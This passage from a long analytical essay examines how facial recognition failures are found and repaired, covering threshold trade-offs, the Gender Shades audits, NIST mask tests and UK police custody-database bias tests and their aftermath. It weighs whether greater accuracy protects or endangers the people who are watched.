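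Mislabeled data, such as the Amazon reviews filed under the wrong rating, is another obstacle, because training methods that prioritize high-loss examples may force a model to memorize the wrong labels.

The tool was good at finding weak spots on face photographs, but it did not work as an automatic repair. These were preliminary tests of one training scheme, and d'Eon and colleagues did not try the obvious alternative of collecting more side views. They recommend that a person look at what the tool finds, label the problem, and then turn to new data or an existing training method, which a surveillance company would also have to do.

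### Repairs that leave the model alone

Moving the threshold is the easiest repair, since it needs no new data or training. A single threshold for every image only trades false matches against missed matches, a trade-off that British police have argued over. But an operator who knows which kinds of image the system fails on can set a separate threshold for them. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two frontal pictures of the same person usually score about 0.8, a frontal and a side view of the same person score about 0.55, and pictures of different people score about 0.3. A threshold of 0.6 would miss most side views. The operator could keep it for frontal faces and use 0.45 for side views, which would recover many of the missed matches but add some false ones.

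Some failures require better images. Jain and colleagues added random noise to half of the images in a test set, and their method identified noisy images as hard. They didn't attempt a repair because they expected that neither extra training weight nor extra data would help with images that were hard to read. The security-camera results suggest that this was a bit too pessimistic, since training on degraded faces did help there. But training can't recover a face that the camera didn't capture. To capture it, the owner needs a brighter lamp, a lower camera or a second camera across the street.

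When a better image can't be taken, the system can pass hard cases to a person. Jain and colleagues found that a model looking for fluid around the lungs had particular trouble with X-rays taken from the front, a position used for patients who are too ill to stand. These X-rays made up 38% of the images without fluid but 55% of the fluid-free images the model got wrong. Since these patients can't stand for a different X-ray, a hospital can send their images straight to a radiologist.

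A surveillance operator could do the same with faces in shadow. If 2% of 100,000 faces a day were in deep shadow, staff would have to examine 2,000 a day, and they might not do much better than the software. The wrongful arrests in the United States also show that human review offers little protection when the reviewer trusts the software.

### How much a repair is worth

A dramatic improvement in one failure regime may hardly matter overall. If a repair leaves everything else unchanged,

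overall gain = the regime's share of inputs × the fall in its error rate

Suppose a repair cuts the error rate on side views from 30% to 10%, a fall of 20 percentage points. Overall accuracy rises by 0.4 points if side views are 2% of inputs (0.02 × 20), and by 8 points if they are 40%.

The importance of a failure depends partly on how often the conditions that cause it occur where the owner uses the system, which may be very different from how often they occur in the test data. Sagar, Taparia and Senanayake (2024), in *Failures Are Fated, But Can Be Faded*, give the example of a driverless car that fails equally often in rain and in snow. If the car will drive only in a tropical city, its makers should fix the failures in rain and ignore those in snow.

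Sagar and colleagues also warn that reducing one failure may increase another, in which case the loss must be subtracted from the gain. The teddy bear repair raised accuracy by 37.5 points on images of white, sitting teddy bears, the slice it targeted, but lowered it by 3.8 points on unrelated images. If we ignore slices that shared a feature with the target, the repair would lower overall accuracy unless the target slice made up more than about 9% of the images.

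This arithmetic suggests that side views and shadow, two of the weak spots the Spotlight found on FairFace, matter more to street cameras than to the usual benchmarks. That is an inference from how the pictures are taken, not a measurement. The subject of a passport photo or mugshot has to face the camera in decent light. A street camera usually hangs above head height and films people walking past, looking at their phones or wearing hats, often after dark. Side views and shadowed faces should therefore make up a much larger share of its footage.

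If so, a repair that barely improves results on a benchmark of neatly posed portraits could help a police force a lot. It would do very little for a company whose software unlocks phones, because phone owners look straight at the screen.

### Two ways to spend an improvement

Once the model is better, its owner still has to decide how to use the improvement. In an invented example, 100,000 people walk past a camera in a day, and 20 of them are on a watchlist. The system misses 30% of the people on the watchlist, so it finds 14. It also wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, which is about 100 people.

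After the developers repair the model, the operator can set a strict threshold that finds the same 14 people and cuts false alerts from 100 to 20, or a looser one that finds 18 people and still produces 100 false alerts.

| | Wanted people found | Wanted people missed | False alerts | Alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | 14 | 6 | 100 | 12% |
| Repair spent on fewer false alerts | 14 | 6 | 20 | 41% |
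| Repair spent on finding more people | 18 | 2 | 100 | 15% |

The two repaired versions use the same model and differ only in their threshold, which the operator could also set somewhere in between. So the people who built the discovery tool, and even those who made the repair, may not get to decide whether the system spares 80 bystanders a day or catches four more of the people on the list. Which choice is better depends on who is on the list.

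The strict threshold can also expand surveillance. Suppose the operator's staff can check 114 alerts a day, the number the old system produced. With the strict threshold, the repaired system produces only 34 alerts per 100,000 people, so the same staff could cover about 335,000 people. If wanted people are equally common everywhere, the staff would find about 47 of them instead of 14. False alerts would fall to about 67, but the system would watch more than three times as many people.

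## Facial recognition companies after public tests of their errors

Several companies that sell software for analyzing faces learned from public tests where it made errors, and later tests measured what had changed. The testers chose in advance which groups or conditions to test, so the results are only indirect evidence about the failures that discovery tools look for, which have not yet been identified.

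### Gender Shades and the second test

In her written testimony to the US Congress, *Facial Recognition Technology (Part 1)* (2019), Joy Buolamwini recalled that face software failed to detect her dark-skinned face until she put on a white mask. For *Gender Shades* (2018), she and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru then tested commercial products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which sells its software as Face++. They tested whether the products could classify faces as male or female, an easier task than recognising a particular person.

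The two researchers compiled 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. They chose politicians because their identities are public and government websites publish their pictures under permissive licences. Every product misclassified fewer than 1% of the lighter-skinned men, but between 21% and 35% of the darker-skinned women. Buolamwini told Congress that the error rate reached 47% for women with the darkest skin, close to the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

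All three companies released new versions. In August 2018 Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test on the same photographs for *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and added products from Amazon and Kairos, a smaller American company.

| Company | Error on darker-skinned women in *Gender Shades* | Error in *Actionable Auditing* |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
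| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% |

The companies named in the first test did better in the second than the newcomers, Amazon and Kairos, which suggests that public criticism led them to fix their products. But nobody had measured Amazon and Kairos earlier, so they may have been improving too. IBM's second result was also closer to Kairos's than to Microsoft's. Because both tests used the same photographs, a company could have tuned its product to similar pictures without improving it much elsewhere.

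The companies credited better training data for their gains, according to Buolamwini, though their products still did worst on women of colour.

Some of these companies also supplied police or state surveillance. Buolamwini testified that Amazon and IBM supplied face recognition to law enforcement. In October 2019 the US government restricted exports to Megvii, whose product had improved the most of the three, over its alleged role in the repression of Uyghurs. This doesn't prove that *Gender Shades* made anyone easier to track, since the test measured gender classification and a company may use a separate model for face recognition. However, a company that collects more varied faces to fix one model can also use them to train the other.

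The companies were less willing to limit how customers used their products. Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League and a Georgetown University centre asked them to sign a pledge that covered biased results and ruled out lethal uses. Very few signed, and many prominent companies declined when asked directly. Companies may lose customers if they promise to restrict how a product is used, whereas fixing its errors makes it easier to sell.

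### A test on celebrities

*Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) tested whether the improvements carried over to new photographs and other tasks. The researchers built a test set, CelebSET, with 20 photographs of each of 80 celebrities, divided equally among darker-skinned women, darker-skinned men, lighter-skinned women and lighter-skinned men. In October 2019 they used it to test products from Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai, a company that no earlier audit had covered. The table gives the gap, in percentage points, between the groups on which each product did best and worst.

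| Task | Microsoft | Amazon | Clarifai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying gender | 0.25 | 0.50 | 19.10 |
| Estimating age | 29.47 | 29.10 | 11.21 |
| Naming the celebrity | 3.90 | 6.71 | 10.50 |
| Detecting a smile | 8.02 | 9.75 | 3.00 |
| Finding the face in the picture | 4.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Each group had 400 photographs, so Microsoft's gap on gender comes from one misclassified photograph of a darker-skinned woman. Amazon's overall accuracy of 99.75% means four mistakes in 1,600. Even if all four were on darker-skinned women, the error rate for that group would be 1%, compared with 31.4% fourteen months earlier. The two figures come from different photographs, and famous faces may be easier because companies could already have trained on them. Still, the difference in photographs alone is unlikely to explain such a large drop.

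When estimating age to within eight years, Microsoft's and Amazon's products both did far worse on darker-skinned women than on their best group. No earlier audit had tested them on age. Raji and colleagues suggest that audits may push companies to improve only on the tasks for which they have been publicly criticized.

That explanation is plausible, but three companies are too few to establish it. No audit had covered age at any of them, yet their age gaps ranged from 11 to 29 points. Companies can evidently differ by 18 points for reasons unrelated to audits, so the 19-point difference between Clarifai and Microsoft on gender could have other causes too. For example, Microsoft and Amazon are much larger than Clarifai and can spend more on training data. Nobody had measured the age gaps before, so they may have been shrinking too.

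The age results also have problems. The darker-skinned women in CelebSET were 37 on average and the lighter-skinned women 32, so software that makes more errors on older faces would appear to make more errors on darker-skinned women. The researchers also calculated each person's age from the date their photograph was uploaded, which would give the wrong age if the picture had been taken years earlier.

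A better test of whether publishing results causes companies to change their products would measure several tasks at many companies, publish the results for a random half, and measure again. Without such a test, CelebSET is good evidence for the narrower conclusion that a small gap on one task doesn't mean a product has small gaps on others. For example, a buyer who saw only Amazon's gender results would not have known about the gaps in its age results.

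Not every company responded by repairing its product. IBM removed face recognition from its public service in September 2019, and Kairos put its service behind an expensive paywall after *Actionable Auditing*. Both steps kept some developers from using a flawed product, but they also made it harder for outsiders to test software that business customers might still be using. The companies themselves could go on testing it as before. (Raji and colleagues also question whether some of these tasks are worth improving at all.)

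### The search for missing faces

If a product does badly on a group because its training data contains few of their faces, the obvious fix is to find more. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* lists this shortage as one possible cause of higher false match rates. In seven well-known face collections that Buolamwini listed for Congress, darker-skinned people made up between 5% and 36% of the faces.

The lists of celebrities that products can name have the same problem. Raji and colleagues found that, among the people on Clarifai's list whose ethnicity they could identify, about 75% were white and 8% were Black. For Microsoft's list, they estimated 37% white and 21% Black. Microsoft also had the smaller gap at naming celebrities, which is consistent with broader data helping, but a comparison of two companies is weak evidence.

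IBM built a collection called Diversity in Faces from photographs that people had uploaded to Flickr. The licences allowed public use, but neither the people who uploaded the pictures nor the people in them had agreed to help train face recognition.

The Chinese startup CloudWalk went much further in an agreement with the government of Zimbabwe. As Raji and colleagues describe it, the deal would let the company harvest the faces of millions of citizens from street cameras, financial systems, a national face database and the security systems of airports, railways and bus stations. They cite a July 2018 article in *Foreign Policy*, published only months after *Gender Shades*. There is no sign that the audit prompted the deal, and a company that hoped to sell to African governments had its own reasons to want images of African faces.

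As with Rite Aid's system, greater accuracy could spare innocent people from being misidentified, but it could also make tracking everyone more reliable. In Zimbabwe, improving the accuracy would also depend on surveillance, because CloudWalk would gather faces from cameras and databases without citizens' active consent. Its customers in other countries could use the improved model too. It is less clear how much of this happened, because a signed agreement doesn't show that CloudWalk received the data or that its accuracy improved.

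### Masks in 2020

Mask-wearing during the COVID-19 pandemic suddenly gave facial recognition systems a new source of errors. Masks are closer than skin colour to what a discovery tool might report, because they are a condition of the picture rather than a trait of the person, although nobody needed a tool to notice them.

To measure the problem, NIST digitally drew masks onto about six million photographs and had software compare each masked face with an unmasked picture of the same person. The first results, published in July 2020, covered 89 algorithms from before the pandemic. The main effect of masks was that the software failed to recognise people. The most accurate algorithms went from missing about 0.3% of matches to missing about 5%, and many otherwise competent ones missed between 20% and 50%. False matches stayed level or fell slightly.

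The study also gave developers useful detail about which masks caused the most errors. Errors were more common with masks that covered more of the nose, with wide masks than with round ones, and with black masks than with light blue ones. NIST announced that it would next test algorithms designed to handle masked faces.

The second round came out that December and added 65 newer algorithms. The best algorithms now missed between 2.4% and 5% of masked faces. NIST's *Face Recognition Software Shows Improvement in Recognizing Masked Faces* compared this to the state of the technology on unmasked faces in 2017. Some developers had cut their error rates by up to a factor of ten.

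Most improvements were much smaller. The median error rate was only about 25% lower among the newer algorithms, according to Biometric Update's *Face biometrics accuracy identifying mask wearers improves in latest NIST FRVT report*. A cut of that size would take an algorithm that missed 20% of masked faces down to 15%, while a tenfold cut would take it down to 2%. Some new algorithms still missed between 10% and 40% of masked faces, and some pre-pandemic algorithms remained among the best.

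Deep Glint and Paravision led the second round, and VisionLabs ranked near the top. The mask studies used algorithms that companies had submitted to NIST's general test of one-to-one comparison. That test's August 2020 ranking included Idemia, a French company that sells face search to police forces, and NtechLab, whose software Moscow has used on its street cameras. Biometric Update's *Deep Glint and VisionLabs lead latest NIST biometric facial verification report* noted that several of the Chinese companies in the ranking were under US restrictions over alleged human rights violations. But both mask studies compared one photograph with another, whereas police usually search a database.

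Customer demand probably explains more of the improvement than NIST's test does. Biometric Update reports that many companies began developing algorithms with new datasets for masked faces around mid-March, four months before NIST published anything on the subject. Phones and passport gates were already failing to recognise customers wearing masks.

The test could still have helped. Companies could see how they compared with their rivals and which masks were hardest, and they could expect publicity for better versions. But the pandemic and the test affected the whole industry at once, so there is no untested group for comparison. Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka (2020), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6B*, saw evidence that a number of developers had adapted their algorithms, but they did not know which algorithms were designed for masks. Some of the gain may have come from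 newer algorithms being better at recognizing all faces.

Whatever the cause, some companies made large repairs within about eight months of a failure becoming expensive. A discovery tool can reveal a failure, but it doesn't create the same pressure to fix it. If a tool revealed that a product struggled with people looking down at their phones, for example, the company might not fix the problem until a customer complained. That customer could be a police force that relied on street cameras. This is a guess based on a public failure, and companies might respond differently to an obscure one.

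### The gaps in 2026

No comparable emergency has pushed developers to reduce demographic gaps, and these gaps have lasted longer. In a large study published in December 2019, NIST found that most of the algorithms it tested performed differently across demographic groups. NIST intended the results partly to help developers reduce those differences.

The industry replied that the errors were small anyway. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* cites an algorithm with a false match rate of 0.1% for Black women, ten times its rate for white men, and points out that 0.1% is still low. That rate is low for a single comparison, but a search through photographs of 10,000 other Black women would produce about ten false matches, compared with about one at the rate for white men.

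Some developers have reduced the gaps between demographic groups since 2019, according to NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), but products still vary widely. With one algorithm, searches for East Asian women who weren't in the database returned a false match about 200 times as often as searches for Eastern European women. This was partly because the database held more than three times as many East Asian women. With another algorithm, no group's rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women. NIST attributes such gaps to developers who neither train on diverse faces nor train their models to equalize false matches. Buyers can reduce false matches for the worst-affected group by setting a stricter threshold, but the system will then miss more true matches.

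Demographic gaps in errors remained in 2026. In the talk *Face Recognition*, Grother (2026), who leads much of NIST's testing, gave results for an algorithm from the company Innovatrics. Among men aged 20 to 35, it falsely matched about one in 24,000 pairs of Polish men and one in 1,550 pairs of Ghanaian men, a fifteenfold difference. In September, Singal (2026) reported in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* that demographic differences persisted in NIST's latest results for comparing two photographs.

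Companies now have a commercial reason to reduce the errors that public tests reveal. The leading products score so similarly on older tests that they increasingly compete on accuracy across demographic groups and on difficult images, Singal (2026) reported in August in *NIST 1:1 results show facial verification accuracy race is tightening*. Idemia had already advertised almost identical false match rates across groups in an earlier NIST test, according to Biometric Update's *Idemia claims fairest facial verification among most accurate algorithms in latest NIST*. In its 2026 announcement, in Security World Market's *Idemia reinforces position with top NIST test results*, the company claims "top tier" fairness and first place at searching 12 million mugshots. Idemia is describing its own results, but its claims show that a police supplier can sell fairness and a more powerful search as one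 product.

Facial recognition has also improved on difficult images. Grother put his own 2004 portrait into a database with 12 million other people and searched for it using other pictures of himself, most of them taken later. In a demonstration with algorithms from about 2023, the successful searches included a photograph with his head turned 60 degrees. In the 2026 version, they included a full profile and a face in shadow. One man's photographs are weak evidence, and Grother still lists very poor images, long-term ageing, children and injuries as sources of error. But side views and shadow are two of the conditions in which the Spotlight found failures in a much simpler gender classifier. A police force that wants to fix those failures may not need its own debugging tool, because it can buy a newer version of the software, and Grother advises users to upgrade regularly.

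## A British police database, its error tests and what followed

Police forces across Britain share a face search system. By March 2024, government scientists had found that it made far more errors on some groups than on others. The police then had to decide whether to accept fewer leads to make the results fairer. The government also had to decide whether to buy a better system.

The system is part of the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million custody photographs, the pictures officers take of people they detain. An officer with a picture of an unknown suspect, perhaps from a shop's security camera, a doorbell or social media, can compare it with all of them. Forces and other law enforcement agencies run around 25,000 of these searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the tests. (The Home Office is Britain's interior ministry.)

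Each search can return a list of the most similar photographs. A trained operator reviews the list and passes any convincing match to an investigating officer, who should find other evidence before acting. A false match could make anyone in the database a suspect in a crime they had nothing to do with, though it does not harm the unknown person in the picture.

### How the laboratory tested the software

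The Home Office commissioned the tests in winter 2023, alongside work to increase face searching significantly. It wanted the tests to help police understand and reduce bias, and to inform its future investments. *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes how the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, tested the software, which was made by the company Cognitec.

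The researchers used 3,914 photographs of 401 volunteers aged 12 to 76. The Metropolitan Police (London's force) had recruited the volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets for an earlier study. The pictures included mugshots, selfies and snapshots from an officer's phone. The researchers searched for these faces among about 180,000 real custody photographs, with roughly 30,000 from each of six groups (Asian, Black and white women, and Asian, Black and white men).

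In 3,513 searches, the volunteer's own mugshot was in the database, so the software should have found it. In another 3,914, the researchers left it out, so any result above the threshold showed the wrong person. The table shows how often the first kind of search found the right person and how often the second kind returned at least one wrong person. Each search involves about 180,000 comparisons, so the false match rates for the second kind are much higher than the rates for single pairs of photographs.

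| Threshold | Right person found | Wrong person returned, all searches | White subjects | Asian subjects | Black subjects | White women | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 0.1% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 3.2% | 38.5% |
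| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 14.9% | 71.6% |

At the fairly low threshold of 0.80, the software returned a wrong person in 5.5% of searches for Black subjects, 4.0% for Asian subjects and 0.04% for white subjects. The rate was highest for Black women, at 9.9%, compared with 0.4% for Black men. It was also higher for people in their twenties (5.2%) than for people over 41 (0.1%).

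The software did much worse on Black and Asian faces than on white faces. The gaps are too large to be chance, but their exact size is uncertain. The 168 white volunteers account for roughly 1,600 searches, so their false match rate of 0.04% amounts to about one false match, and one more would have doubled the rate. The claim that the software did a hundred times worse on Black and Asian faces is therefore less certain.

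A strict threshold of 0.90 removed the false matches, but the software then found only 83% of the Black men who were in the database, compared with 99% of the Asian men.

The Home Office says that, at the setting police use, the software finds a person who is in the database in over 99% of searches. In the laboratory's tests, the software reached that rate only at thresholds of about 0.80 or lower, where false match rates differed widely between groups. This suggests that the problem affected ordinary police searches, although the Home Office described it as occurring "in a limited set of circumstances".

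Real searches differ from the test in ways that have opposite effects on the number of false matches. The police database is about a hundred times larger, which should produce more false matches at any given threshold. But Black women made up a sixth of the test database and are probably a much smaller share of the real one, which leaves fewer of them to be matched by mistake.

The laboratory also recalculated its results as if the people in the pictures had the same mix of ethnicity and gender as people arrested in England and Wales. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women would have been 9% of the wrong people at the top of the list, although they made up about 1% of arrests. White men would have been 29%, although they made up 69% of arrests. With equal numbers of searches for each group, those shares would have been 37% for Black women and 4% for white men. The laboratory concluded that the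 mix of people police search for can affect the outcome more than the software's bias does.

The test examined results group by group, using mostly sharp pictures of people facing the camera, so it revealed little about the side views and shadowed faces that a failure-discovery tool might pick out.

### A fairer threshold for one month

The Home Office received the draft findings in March 2024, policing minister Sarah Jones said in a written answer to Parliament (*Police*, 2026). Police chiefs learned of the bias that September. Their response became public through leaked or released documents, which Wilding and Boffey described in December 2025 in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*.

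The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, first ordered a higher threshold. The council acknowledged in its documents that this greatly reduced the bias, but the share of searches that returned a possible match also fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads and that, in the words of the documents, "a once effective tactic" now "returned results of limited benefit". The council reversed the change the month after ordering it.

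At 25,000 searches a month, 56% is 14,000 searches with a possible match and 14% is 3,500. The stricter setting would therefore have removed possible matches from about 10,500 searches a month. (The monthly total dates from December 2025, so the number in autumn 2024 may have been lower.)

How much the police lost depends on how many of those 10,500 searches had returned the right person. In the laboratory, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 cut successful searches by only about 7%. If the same happened in practice, and the stricter threshold removed every false match, then the remaining 3,500 searches were all correct and the looser setting had found the right person in about 3,800. On those assumptions, the police lost fewer than 300 good leads a month and avoided more than 10,000 searches that returned only wrong people.

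The strict threshold probably rejected a larger share of correct matches in police use than in the laboratory's tests, because blurred or badly lit pictures of the right person get lower scores than the laboratory's good ones. The laboratory warned that police might need to adjust the threshold to the quality of their pictures. The forces complained about having fewer leads, but that doesn't show how many of the lost leads were correct. To find out, the police would have needed to follow up a sample of them, and neither the documents that the journalists describe nor the government's statements mention such a check.

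The case for the looser setting is that a search result is only a suggestion. A wrong face does little harm if an operator discards it in a few seconds, whereas a missed match could leave a rapist unidentified. As of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, but nobody knew how many people the police had questioned after a false match. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's face recognition, asked whether the technology "only becomes useful if users accept racial and gender biases".

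By March 2026, the record on arrests looked worse. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a letter from Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights to the home secretary, raised allegations that police had wrongly arrested men from ethnic minorities after face recognition errors. In one case, they had arrested an Asian man over a burglary 100 miles away.

The laboratory had no say in how police used its findings. Jones told Parliament in March 2026 that one chief constable sets the threshold for every force on behalf of the council, and that the Home Office issues no guidance on it. The stated aim is to balance fairness against the need to find true matches. In October 2024 the police gave leads more weight than fairness, though they knew about the measured bias.

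Outsiders could not object to the bias because they did not know about it. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), learned of it only in late November 2025, some 20 months after the Home Office. The ICO called this "disappointing" in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). The government published the test a week later. Even then, the Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell journalists which threshold was in use.

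### The replacement and its delays

The Home Office has bought new software through an open competition from Idemia, the French supplier that advertises both fairness and first place at searching mugshots. Bidders were judged partly on how well their software performed in the Home Office's own tests. The National Physical Laboratory then tested Idemia's software for bias, using similar methods and data. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of that second test, the software can search with high accuracy at settings where performance does not vary significantly between demographic groups.

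That is good news, but the words "settings where" matter, because the old software had such settings too, at least for false matches. At a threshold of 0.85, the laboratory found no statistically significant differences between groups, and the software still found the right person in 97.4% of searches. The police had a fairer setting available in 2024 and gave it up after a month. In its letter, the Joint Committee on Human Rights asked whether police would have to keep to the new software's fair settings or could choose others. In its summary, the Home Office treats later changes to the settings as a matter for police policy.

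A test with a few hundred volunteers can find "no significant variation" and still miss a small difference. When police run 300,000 searches a year, even a small difference can affect many people.

Better software may help mainly by making the fair setting easier for police to accept. They will have less reason to complain about a strict threshold if it still gives them plenty of leads, even from poor pictures. The same improvement would also make the system more powerful.

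The new software will reach general use nearly three years after the draft findings, at the earliest. In December 2025 the Home Office expected police to try it out early in 2026. In late March, Jones said those trials would happen "in the coming months" as part of a £26 million national system. On November 4, 2026, the Home Office said in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) that forces could roll it out "from next year".

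### Inspectors check the human safeguard

The government's main answer to the bias was that people check every match. It said these checks had always been in place, and the police reissued their training and guidance to remind operators of them. The government also asked the police inspectorate, His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services, to examine how well the safeguards worked.

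The inspectorate reported on November 11, 2026. As reported by the Guardian and summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), its findings undermine the government's defence. Some investigators didn't know that a face match was intelligence, not evidence. Some acted on possible matches without making enough further enquiries, and in a few cases officers relied so heavily on a match that they took inappropriate action. The software was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

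These findings don't show that checks are usually careless, and the inspectors said the worst cases were few. But the decision to keep the looser threshold depended on people catching the extra false matches.

The inspectors also found users searching with blurred pictures and pictures containing several faces. The laboratory had mostly tested volunteers looking into a decent camera, so its error rates may not apply to these searches. A more rigorous test would use pictures that police submit, and a failure-discovery tool could sort the errors by blur, angle or lighting. The test would need the correct identity for each picture, which police have only when they later identified the person.

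### A duty to test, and more cameras

A week before the inspectors reported, the government had announced plans for new laws that would require independent tests for bias by age, gender and race in any technology that law enforcement uses. A new watchdog would oversee police use and, in extreme cases, could ask a court to stop a force from using a system. Another rule, aimed at live systems, would let police use facial recognition only when they had reason to think wanted people might be in an area.

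Live facial recognition checks the faces of people walking past a camera against a watchlist. It is separate from searching the custody photographs, and the bias figures for Cognitec's software do not apply to it. The Home Office says the algorithm in the live facial recognition vans it funds has already had its own independent test.

Part of the planned duty already exists. Jones told Parliament in April 2026 that software the Home Office supplies or pays for must go through an independent bias test, which helps determine the setting police use. The new law would extend testing to systems that police forces buy with other money. Parliament had not passed it by early December 2026. In July, Lord Foster, who chairs a committee on justice and home affairs, asked the home secretary "why it's all taking so long", according to Biometric Update's *UK home secretary pressed over delays to facial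 recognition legislation*.

Police are expanding their use of facial recognition without waiting for the law. They had deployed live facial recognition 613 times by late September 2025, including 463 times in 2024 and 2025 (Jacques, 2025, *Report calls for national police LFR coordination capability*). A minister told the House of Lords that the government has since put over £11 million into 40 more live units, enough to triple the number of vans (Hansard, 2026, *Counterterrorism*). More forces are adopting phone apps that let an officer check a person's identity on the spot. At least one force has discussed using drones to identify people at protests (Wilding and Dathan, 2026, *Police expand use of facial recognition apps*).

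Ministers point to the results of a pilot in Croydon, south London, where fixed cameras led to 173 arrests between October 2025 and March 2026. The Metropolitan Police said the cameras scanned almost half a million people and produced one false alert, but Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* noted that the force had not released its full evaluation. The police figures would mean about one arrest for every 2,900 faces scanned. The force also reported a 10.5% fall in crime in the area, but crime can fall for many reasons, and Jones acknowledged in April that the Home Office had not formally assessed the cameras' effect on local crime rates.

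### What the test changed

Supporters of testing can reasonably count this history as a success. Scientists measured an injustice that fell mainly on Black and Asian people, and the government published the figures. It then bought software that can work more fairly, ordered an inspection and promised to make testing compulsory. These steps would have been much harder to demand without the figures.

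A critic of surveillance could argue that the test helps the government expand it. The Home Office commissioned the test while working to increase face searches, and published the results on the same day that it opened a consultation on wider use. The police will get newer software, which the Home Office also tested for checking people's identities in the street. Ministers can now answer the charge of racism by pointing to a test. Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* quotes Neil Basu, a former head of counter-terrorism policing, who supported the plans by saying that the live system "was, but no longer is, discriminatory". The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) lists "supporting adoption of emerging biometric and overt surveillance technologies" among the law's purposes.

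Both accounts fit the events, but the evidence doesn't show that the test caused as much as they claim. The test's most direct effect on the software's use was the higher threshold, which lasted a month. The reissued training and the inspection were also responses to it.

The link between the test and the replacement is weaker. The Home Office presents the purchase as a response to the findings, but it had said the test would inform investment in a system it already planned to use more, so it might well have bought new software anyway. Earlier tests also suggest that measuring a bias is not enough to get it fixed. The police kept using an upgraded search after the Home Office found in 2022 that it returned seven times as many correct matches, but that false matches were more common for women and performance varied between racial groups.

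The test of the custody database can't explain the growth in live cameras, which use a separate algorithm, because that growth was well under way before the results came out. The test may have made further growth easier to defend, but public support was already broad. In Home Office research from 2025, 64% of the public backed police use of facial recognition and 11% opposed it, according to POST, Parliament's science office. Without a similar country that skipped the tests to compare against, nobody can say how much difference they made.

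Little had improved for people in the database by November 2026. The inspectors found that the bias remained, and the replacement had not yet been generally rolled out. So far the test has produced findings and promises of change, and any gains in fairness or power should come mostly from 2027 onward.

The planned law would make this kind of testing a permanent requirement for every facial recognition system that British police use. The required test is related to the Spotlight, although the Spotlight paper did not consider surveillance a likely use of the tool. The test would compare results group by group, so a force could comply without looking for failures on side views or in poor light. However, a supplier that has to pass has a good reason to search for weak spots first, perhaps including combinations such as young Black women, which the laboratory's published comparison did not separate.

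## When a system's failures protect the people it watches

Some people are safer when a system fails to recognise them, though critics of the British search mostly wanted it to recognise everyone equally well. Police in Baltimore used face recognition to identify people who took part in the 2015 unrest after Freddie Gray, a Black man, died of injuries he suffered in police custody. Anyone the software missed had a better chance of staying anonymous. A miss can also protect a refugee whose former government searches for her in photographs posted abroad, or a member of a persecuted minority who walks past a street camera. If engineers find and fix the software's failure to recognise faces in profile, all of these people lose some protection.

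The use of face recognition on protesters is also in dispute in India, where the Supreme Court had taken up a challenge to it by early November 2026, according to Crow's Nest's news round-up *Southampton police deploy facial recognition* (2026).

### Hassein's objection to better recognition

In *Against Black Inclusion in Facial Recognition*, the programmer and organizer Nabil Hassein (2017) responded to people who wanted to correct the software's poor performance on Black faces. Hassein had heard Joy Buolamwini describe her experience with the white mask and sympathized with her, but asked who would benefit if the software could reliably identify Black people.

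Hassein, a police and prison abolitionist, considered police use of the technology the most important. Researchers at Georgetown University had found that half of American adults were already in a police face recognition database. Hassein expected police to use any improvement against Black people and never to hold officers accountable, so saw no reason to help improve the technology. Hassein thought being hard to recognise might even bring "some temporary advantages".

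Others have objected to how companies collect images of faces. When Google collected images of people with dark skin, the activist Malkia Cyril said that "the goal should not be to improve the accuracy" of such an invasive system, as quoted in MediaJustice's *Google reportedly targeted people with dark skin to improve facial recognition*. An essay published by the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, describes Black homeless people in Los Angeles and Atlanta who received five-dollar Starbucks gift cards for face scans. The essay compares this to "predatory inclusion", Keeanga-Yamahtta Taylor's term for programmes that bring marginalised people in and leave them worse off.

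Hassein's argument is weak where it assumes that software which is bad at recognising a group will hide its members. That was true of Buolamwini's program, which found no face. But the error rates that differ most between groups are those for false matches. A likely reason is that a model trained on few Black faces gives many of them similar representations. A Black woman's picture then scores high against other pictures of her, but also against pictures of other Black women. She is still about as easy to find, but the software returns other women as well.

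In the British tests, poor recognition hid some Black men, but only at the strictest threshold, which police used for at most a month, if at all.

### Who suffers from the other kind of error

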